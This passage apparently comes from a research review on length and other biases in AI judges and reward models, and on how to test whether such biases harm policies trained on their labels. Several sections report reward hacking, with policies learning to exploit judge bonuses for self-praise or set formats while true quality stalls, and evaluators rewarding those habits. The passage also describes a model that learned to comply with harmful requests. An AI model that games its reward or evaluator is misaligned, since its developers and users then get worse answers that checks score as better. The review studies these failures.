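In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) also trained a judge to disregard order, length and formatting. The judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% for the model they started with. But a version that skipped the training stage aimed at bias reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the other stages. Again, they did not train a policy on the judge's labels.

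Combining judges is cheaper than retraining them. The UDA method adjusts each judge's ratings towards the consensus of all the judges, and Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the average correlation with human rankings of models from 0.65 to 0.81. They designed it to rank models, not to label training data, and it would not remove a bias that most of the judges share.

### Editing a judge's internal representations

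Researchers can also try to correct a bias while the judge is running. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a direction in each judge's internal activations that corresponded to length, and removed it. Their measure of length bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight reversal. The judges' agreement with human labels did not change, so removing the bias apparently did not make them better at assessing quality.

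A judge can give the wrong verdict on a pair even when its activations contain enough information for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a judge's activations, on human labels. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the probe matched human judgments 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' own verdicts. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, a probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for one trained on shuffled labels.

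They also trained policies, which few studies of debiased judges do. They labelled the same pairs with the judge's verdicts, a simpler probe and human preferences, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set of labels using DPO. The model favoured the human-preferred answer in 46.3% of held-out LLMBar pairs after training on the verdicts, 78.7% after training on the probe's labels and 82.5% after training on human labels. On RewardBench 2, which misleads the judges less, the gains from using the probe were only 1 to 3 points.

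It isn't clear that the better policies were less biased about length. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time, about as often as the policy trained on the probe's labels. On RewardBench 2, a classifier that uses only length is right 96% of the time, the same rate as the policies trained on human labels. The policies may have learned to judge content or just a rule about length that happened to work on each benchmark. They only chose between existing answers, so the test couldn't show what they would write.

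*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a way to adjust the neurons in a reward model that respond to five traits, including length, exclamation marks and bold text. It uses AI judges to evaluate the effect on alignment, and acknowledges that these judges may have biases similar to the ones the method is meant to remove.

### Penalizing length during training

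A developer can leave the judge alone and charge the policy for every word. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model whose accuracy and confidence had held steady under GRPO when nothing corrected for length. They subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four times at each value, using a different random seed each time. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and answers were capped at 256 tokens during training. They then asked each policy 1,000 open trivia questions and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

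| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct on multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But at λ = 8, the policies were wrong more often on open questions and slightly more confident. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, and the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked.

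Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one trait pushes the policy towards another. Their explanation is that hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. They did not measure whether the reward model scored confident answers higher in these runs, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The size of the harm is also uncertain. With only four runs at λ = 8, the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions is 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes could be due to chance. Neither setting significantly changed how often policies abandoned correct answers when a user pushed back.

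Training for 600 steps without a penalty added only about 12 tokens to the average answer and caused none of this damage, which supports the sceptic's view.

The correction was also severe. On the pairs Zhou and colleagues used, the same reward model scored the better answer about 9 points above the worse one on average, so a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens could cancel most of a typical difference in quality. It pushed the answers well below their original length. A milder penalty might have removed the extra 12 tokens harmlessly, and λ = 4 came close to doing so. But this defence of the sceptic's position depends on the bias having been small to begin with, and doesn't show that the correction is safe.

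### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by testing whether its scores still rise with length on a stored set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a check can't establish how the correction will affect a policy, even if it includes the true quality of every stored answer.

A simplified version of their argument uses two traits, length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations of the reference model's answers. Suppose the traits follow bell curves with correlation ρ, and the reward is $w_L$ times length plus $w_C$ times confidence. The best policy under the usual penalty then shifts average confidence by

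$$\frac{w_C + \rho\, w_L}{\beta}$$

Removing the reward for length sets $w_L$ to zero, which changes average confidence by $-\rho\, w_L / \beta$. With $w_L$ and β both at 0.1, the outcome depends entirely on ρ:

- If longer answers tend to be more hesitant (ρ = −0.5), confidence rises by half a standard deviation, because the reward for length had been holding it down.
- If the two traits are unrelated, confidence doesn't change.
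- If longer answers tend to be more confident (ρ = 0.5), confidence falls by half a standard deviation.

Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and stored answers, so every test score computed from them is the same. Only the reference model's tendencies differ. In the first case, quality improves and no other unwanted trait shifts. In the second, quality improves but another unwanted trait shifts. In the third, another unwanted trait shifts and quality doesn't improve. In the fourth, quality falls.

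Measures that depend only on which answer scores higher also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves all of a reward model's scores, the ranking of answers stays the same, but the change has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Optimization is weaker, so both the biases and the real improvements in the policy shrink.

Reply length and agreement with the user can be correlated in practice. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Training a model to write shorter replies could therefore also train it to agree with users more, although the penalized policies in the same study showed no clear sign of this.

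### Published corrections under optimization

Other researchers' published methods show the same gap between test and training. One method estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, then had each model pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-64 selection, like GRPO, compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

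Correcting the reward models had modest effects on quality. In length-controlled comparisons, answers picked by the corrected models had win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against answers picked by the uncorrected ones. On school maths problems, one reward model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others changed by less than a percentage point.

A second method, which removes a length direction from the reward model's activations, did better. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the win rate for four of them, but lowered the fifth model's win rate to 46.2%. Several of the researchers, including Lamparth, helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful. Still, the results suggest that some corrections work most of the time.

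The right strength for a correction may be clear only after training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes four training runs on mathematics that used a learned critic's score as the reward, each with a different amount of an estimated length correction. Without the correction, the reward favoured short answers, and the policy's answers became 35% shorter. With the full correction they became 34% longer, and with the two intermediate amounts their length changed by −4% and +13%. The critic was not the kind of AI judge discussed here, but the result shows that applying a correction in full can reverse a bias instead of removing it.

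Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. That would require measuring both quality and other unwanted traits in the optimized policy's answers. In five of the works, quality fell in at least one setting, including two whose methods failed only in the re-test. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other traits, and the remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of an optimized policy.

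A lack of evidence that the corrections work does not show that they fail, and twelve research teams did find that their policies improved. That may be enough for a developer who cares mainly about average quality. It is less reassuring for someone worried about confident errors, because none of the 30 works measured how confident the resulting policies had become.

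## What evidence would settle the question

Researchers could settle the question by training copies of one model on the same prompts and answers, varying only the labels on near-ties. Consistent differences between the trained models would then have to come from those labels.

Yue and Vance have run a small experiment of this kind, though not on near-ties. They set the grader's verdicts by hand on the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states and kept all other verdicts fixed. When the grader rejected none of the twelve, the trained policy refused to answer questions about 31% of the other former-state capitals it had known. It refused 85% when the grader rejected four and 97% when it rejected all twelve. With a more lenient grader, refusals went from 5% to 90%. A few consistent labels can therefore have a large effect. But these were short factual answers, and it is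 unknown whether the same happens in open-ended writing.

### Six sets of labels

Suppose a dataset has 60,000 pairs, and 7,500 of them are near-ties in which one answer is longer. The judge picks the longer answer in 68.7% of these, the rate in Mikhailov's study. Researchers would train policies on six versions of the dataset:

| Version | Labels on the near-ties | Labels on the clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
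| Judge | The judge's own | Unchanged |
| Random | Coin flips | Unchanged |
| Panel | Chosen by a group of people | Unchanged |
| Reversed | The longer answer wins 31.3% | Unchanged |
| Removed | None, because the pairs are left out | Unchanged |
| Control | Coin flips | About 2,800 changed to favour the longer answer |

To make the reversed version, researchers would relabel about 2,800 randomly chosen near-ties that the longer answer had won, lowering the longer answer's win rate to 31.3%. Swapping all 7,500 labels would produce the same rate, but it would also reverse everything the judge got right about small differences in quality. The longer answer's win rate is 18.7 points above 50% in the judge's labels and the same distance below it in the reversed labels. The answers from the two resulting policies should therefore differ in length about twice as much as either policy's answers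 differ from those of the policy trained on coin flips. Comparing these two policies is thus the most sensitive test of whether training picks up the bias.

Comparing the judge and panel versions would not isolate the effect of the bias, because the panel's labels may also reflect real differences that the judge missed. If the random version's coin flips also produce a better policy than the judge's labels do, missing information can't explain why the judge's labels did worse, because coin flips contain no information about the answers.

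The version without near-ties needs extra passes over the clear pairs so that every policy trains for the same number of steps. Even then, removing near-ties has effects besides removing the bias, because Chen and colleagues found that randomly labelled ties can hold a policy back from extreme behaviour.

In the control, researchers would take pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better and label the longer one the winner, changing as many labels as the reversal does. If these wrong labels harm the trained model far more than the judge's near-tie labels do, developers should worry about clear mistakes first.

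### Finding near-ties without the judge

A study needs to identify near-ties without using the scores of the judge being tested, because those scores already contain the judge's bias. Pang and colleagues used an AI rater's scores to define small gaps between answers and AI judges to evaluate the trained policies, so any bias the rater and judges shared could have affected both steps.

The policy being trained is no better a guide to whether a label is correct. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's margin on each pair to treat the label as correct, reversed or tied. The method averaged a 60.5% win rate against ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. But a policy that has learned to favour longer answers will have a large margin on some pairs whose answers are equally good, and the method may then treat a biased label as correct.

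People can identify near-ties, but it takes many votes. Ten people voting on two equally good answers will split 6–4 or closer about 66% of the time. They will also do so 34% of the time when 70% of people would prefer one of the answers. With thirty votes and a split of 18–12 or closer, those rates become 80% and 16%, but 7,500 pairs would then need 225,000 votes.

A cheaper approach is to select likely ties with several unrelated models and have people check a random sample of them. The sample would show whether people prefer the longer answer more than half the time overall. If people split evenly, some pairs could still have real differences, but those differences would not favour longer answers on average.

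To make better use of a limited number of human votes, Du and colleagues propose estimating human preferences and the judge's bias together, and choosing the pairs that best separate the two. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced the estimated shortfall in the resulting policy by 29.1% compared with a method that ignored the judge's bias when choosing pairs.

The panel may also share the judge's bias, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that agreement among raters would not reveal this. Panel members should therefore have time and sources to check facts. Researchers could give them some pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, which differ mainly in one trait. If a panel prefers obviously padded answers in these pairs, researchers shouldn't use it to choose the near-ties.

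### What to measure

People who don't know which policy wrote which answer should compare the policies on new prompts, once with the answers as written and once using only answers of similar length. The first comparison includes any harm from padding, which is the harm in dispute. The second shows whether anything besides length has changed, though it leaves out prompts where one policy always writes much more.

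Researchers should also measure several traits in the policies' own answers, since Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting one trait can shift another. They should check factual claims against sources, and test calibration by asking each policy how likely its answers are to be right. They should count serious errors separately for each kind of prompt, because overall figures can hide a loss in one category, as they did for Yue and Vance's policies.

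The evaluator that compares the trained policies must not share the judge's bias. Suppose the policy trained on the judge's labels writes longer answers than the panel-trained policy, and they are worse by 0.20 on the Bradley-Terry scale. An unbiased evaluator would prefer them in 45% of comparisons, but one that adds 0.40 for the extra length would prefer them in 55%, so the harm would look like an improvement. Collecting more comparisons would narrow the uncertainty around 55% without correcting the bias.

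Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one policy with an ordinary AI judge and another with a bonus for self-praising answers. The self-praising policy scored lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, where an AI evaluator compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluator gave it higher scores because of the habits it had picked up. Using a stronger AI judge as the evaluator isn't enough either, because the reference judge in the experiment by Liu and colleagues gave high scores to text that ignored users' requests.

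### How many comparisons it takes

If two policies are equally good, each should win 50% of comparisons. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of $p$ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of comparisons needed is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% requires about 780 comparisons. A win rate of 52% requires about 4,900, and 51% requires about 19,600, because halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number needed.

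Many published tests are too small to detect a slight loss of quality. The table shows the lowest win rate that a direct comparison of each size would detect 80% of the time.

| Test | Comparisons | Lowest win rate it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna questions, used by Cho and colleagues | 80 | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues' summaries | 256 | 59% |
| AlpacaEval, used by Pang and colleagues | 805 | 55% |
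| Xu and colleagues' test prompts | about 4,000 | 52% |

These figures are generous because several studies compared each policy with a baseline rather than with the other policy. Detecting a two-point difference between two win rates against a baseline takes about 9,800 comparisons for each policy, or 19,600 in total, if the results are independent. Comparing the two policies directly takes about 4,900 in total.

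The calculation also ignores variation between training runs. Training on the same data with a different random seed gives a slightly different policy. If changing the seed typically moves the win rate between two policies by 1 point, detecting a two-point difference with eight pairs of training runs takes about 6,500 comparisons in total. If it moves the win rate by 2 points, detecting the same difference would require sixteen pairs of runs and about 9,600 comparisons. The extra runs may be feasible for small models. Yue and Vance's runs took about three hours each on one modest graphics processor, though training on long answers would take longer.

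Detecting a rise in a rare error from 0.1% to 0.2% of answers takes about 23,500 answers from each policy. Only about 430 are needed if researchers write prompts that make the error more common, so that the rise is from 5% to 10%. The experiment therefore needs a separate set of risky prompts, such as questions about drug interactions.

### What each side predicts

Researchers can vary the size of the bias by setting how often the labels favor the longer answer in a near-tie, for example 55%, 69% or 100% of the time. GRPO doesn't train on stored pairs, so they can train a reward model on each set of labels and use it to score the policy's answers. Repeated rounds need fresh labels on each policy's new answers, so the answers are the same at every bias level only in the first round.

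| Change | If the bias does real harm | If the effect is minor |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller β | The trait becomes more common and quality falls | The trait may become more common, but quality holds |
| Larger bias on near-ties | Quality falls even though the clear pairs have correct labels | Quality falls only when the bias also overturns clear pairs |
| Training method | GRPO and winner-only DPO do more harm than training on soft labels | Methods may differ in style but hardly in quality |
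| More rounds | The damage grows with each round | Growth stops once exaggerated answers start to lose |

The formulas from earlier sections make the first row more exact. If near-ties are an eighth of the data and the judge picks the answer with the trait in 55% of them, the fitted bonus is about 0.09, as before, or −0.09 with reversed labels. If 20% of the reference model's answers have the trait, the best policies at β = 0.1 would show it in 38% of answers with the judge's labels and 9% with reversed labels. At β = 0.05, the shares would be 60% and 4%.

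Actual training may fall well short of these figures. But if the two policies barely differ in the trait even at β = 0.05, the model isn't learning the bias, and the case for harm fails for that model and method. Shapira and colleagues also predict which way weak optimization should move the trait, so a shift the other way would count against their theory.

Even if the trait spreads, showing harm also requires evidence of a loss that matters to users. The case for harm would fail if, at every setting, the policy trained on the judge's labels performed about as well as the panel-trained policy on human comparisons, factual accuracy, calibration and serious errors. The sceptic's case would fail if the judge-trained policy were clearly worse than both the panel-trained policy and one trained on coin flips.

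A large enough loss would also undermine the bounded-loss argument. If the bias decides 55% of ties, the loss under that argument should be at most about 0.20, which corresponds to a 55% win rate for the panel-trained policy. A much higher win rate would suggest that the bonus had grown on answers unlike those in the training data.

### Deciding in advance what counts as minor

Both sides could accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the effect is minor. They should therefore agree on a threshold before training starts. One way is to multiply how far each trait shifts by what each unit of the shift costs users:

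$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{g} w_g \sum_{k} \Delta_{kg}\, c_{kg}$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of prompts of kind $g$, $\Delta_{kg}$ is the shift in trait $k$ on those prompts, and $c_{kg}$ is the harm per unit of that shift. To estimate $c_{kg}$ for length, researchers could add padding to good answers without changing anything else, then measure how much less often people choose them. If 50 words of padding lower the win rate by 1 point and the policy's answers grow by 60 words, the expected harm is 1.2 points, which would be minor under a limit of 2 points.

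Serious harm on a few prompts could fall within an overall limit. Suppose an assertive tone becomes 20 percentage points more common on all prompts. The tone doesn't affect the win rate on 95% of prompts, but the other 5% are medical questions, where assertive answers win 30 points less often than cautious ones. The win rate then falls by 6 points on medical questions but only 0.3 points overall. The agreement should therefore include a limit for each kind of prompt and another for serious errors.

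The formula assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the shift and that traits don't interact. The direct human comparison tests these assumptions. If the measured loss is much greater than the formula predicts, an unmeasured trait may also have changed.

A small test may miss a large effect, so a result that isn't statistically significant does not show that the effect is small. To show that the loss is under 2 percentage points, the whole 95% confidence interval for the judge-trained policy's win rate has to lie above 48%. If the policies are equal, about 4,900 comparisons give an 80% chance of getting such an interval, before allowing for differences between seeds.

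Researchers can also stop themselves from changing the test after seeing the results. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a small preregistered study with AI judges in which the selection was locked with a cryptographic hash before a blind test.

### Tests with a known reward

Synthetic experiments are cheaper because researchers define the true reward themselves and need no human panel. Wang and colleagues used one AI judge's score as the clean reward and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen trait (certain words, a format, blessings or self-praise). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

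In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while its clean reward stalled or fell. In the other two it did not, perhaps because it seldom produced the trait and so had few chances to learn from the bonus. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to begin earlier for traits that were correlated with good answers at the start of training. If that pattern holds more widely, a policy would learn to exploit a length bonus quickly, since longer answers are often better.

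Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Exploitation began sooner with a larger bonus, but the trait then spread at about the same speed. They attribute that speed to how hard the trait is for the model to produce. GRPO's rescaling could also make the speeds similar when the scores differ little apart from the bonus.

These bonuses were too large to represent a slight preference. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, so the bonus could easily outweigh a real difference in quality. A closer test would give a bonus of perhaps 0.02, and only when the clean scores in a group are almost equal. It would cost little more than the original experiment. But the clean scores themselves come from an AI judge, so such a test can more easily show how a bias spreads than whether it harms people.

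### Tracing a trait to its training pairs

Researchers can also start from a trained model and look for the pairs that gave it a trait. An influence function estimates how the error on a chosen set of test pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

$$I_i = -\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $i$, $\nabla L_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient on the test pairs, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the fitted model. If the preferred answers in the test pairs are short and helpful, a high $I_i$ means that training pair $i$ makes the model worse at recognizing such answers.

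Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores can identify biased labels in a reward model's training data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 pairs to favour longer answers. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 80% of the time. For labels flipped to favour sycophantic answers, the rate was 71%. When the test pairs used to compute the scores came from a different dataset, the rate for length fell to 62%.

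They also applied the method to the original human labels. Among the 100 pairs with the highest scores for length bias, people judged 47 labels to be wrong and 15 pairs to be ties. Among 100 random pairs, people judged 13 labels to be wrong and 18 pairs to be ties. The pairs that contributed most to length bias were more often clear mistakes than the random pairs were, but no more often ties. This gives the sceptic some support, though the sample is small, the labels came from people, not AI judges, and the small effects of many ties could still add up.

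Influence functions take a lot of compute for large models. *Concept Influence* reports that probes, which compare a model's internal activations, perform about as well and run more than ten times as fast.

### Auditing real training data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* used a probe to audit the public training data of OLMo 2 7B. During DPO, the model had learned to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers in each pair matched this change in behaviour.

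Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful responses by 63%, and retraining with the labels on those pairs swapped reduced them by 78%. The deciding experiment would use a similar method, but these pairs were not near-ties in any ordinary sense, because one answer complied with a request and the other refused.

The method may work less well for style. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee looked for the training examples that led to seven behaviours in a related model, including using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour was generally no better than removing examples at random. The exception was refusal, the behaviour that Goodfire traced. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the training data did not make bold text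 less common in the model's answers.

Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired most of these habits and that training only brought them out. They studied supervised training on single answers, and a trait might be easier to trace to preference pairs that directly reward it. Still, failing to find the responsible pairs would not show that the near-ties are harmless.

Laboratories could test this on their own data, much as OpenAI did when it traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward. They already have the answers, the judge's labels and the training code. They could use an independent panel to select near-ties, count how often answers with each trait win, and retrain a small model with the near-tie labels reversed. Publishing only the win rates and trait counts would let outsiders assess the effect without seeing the data.
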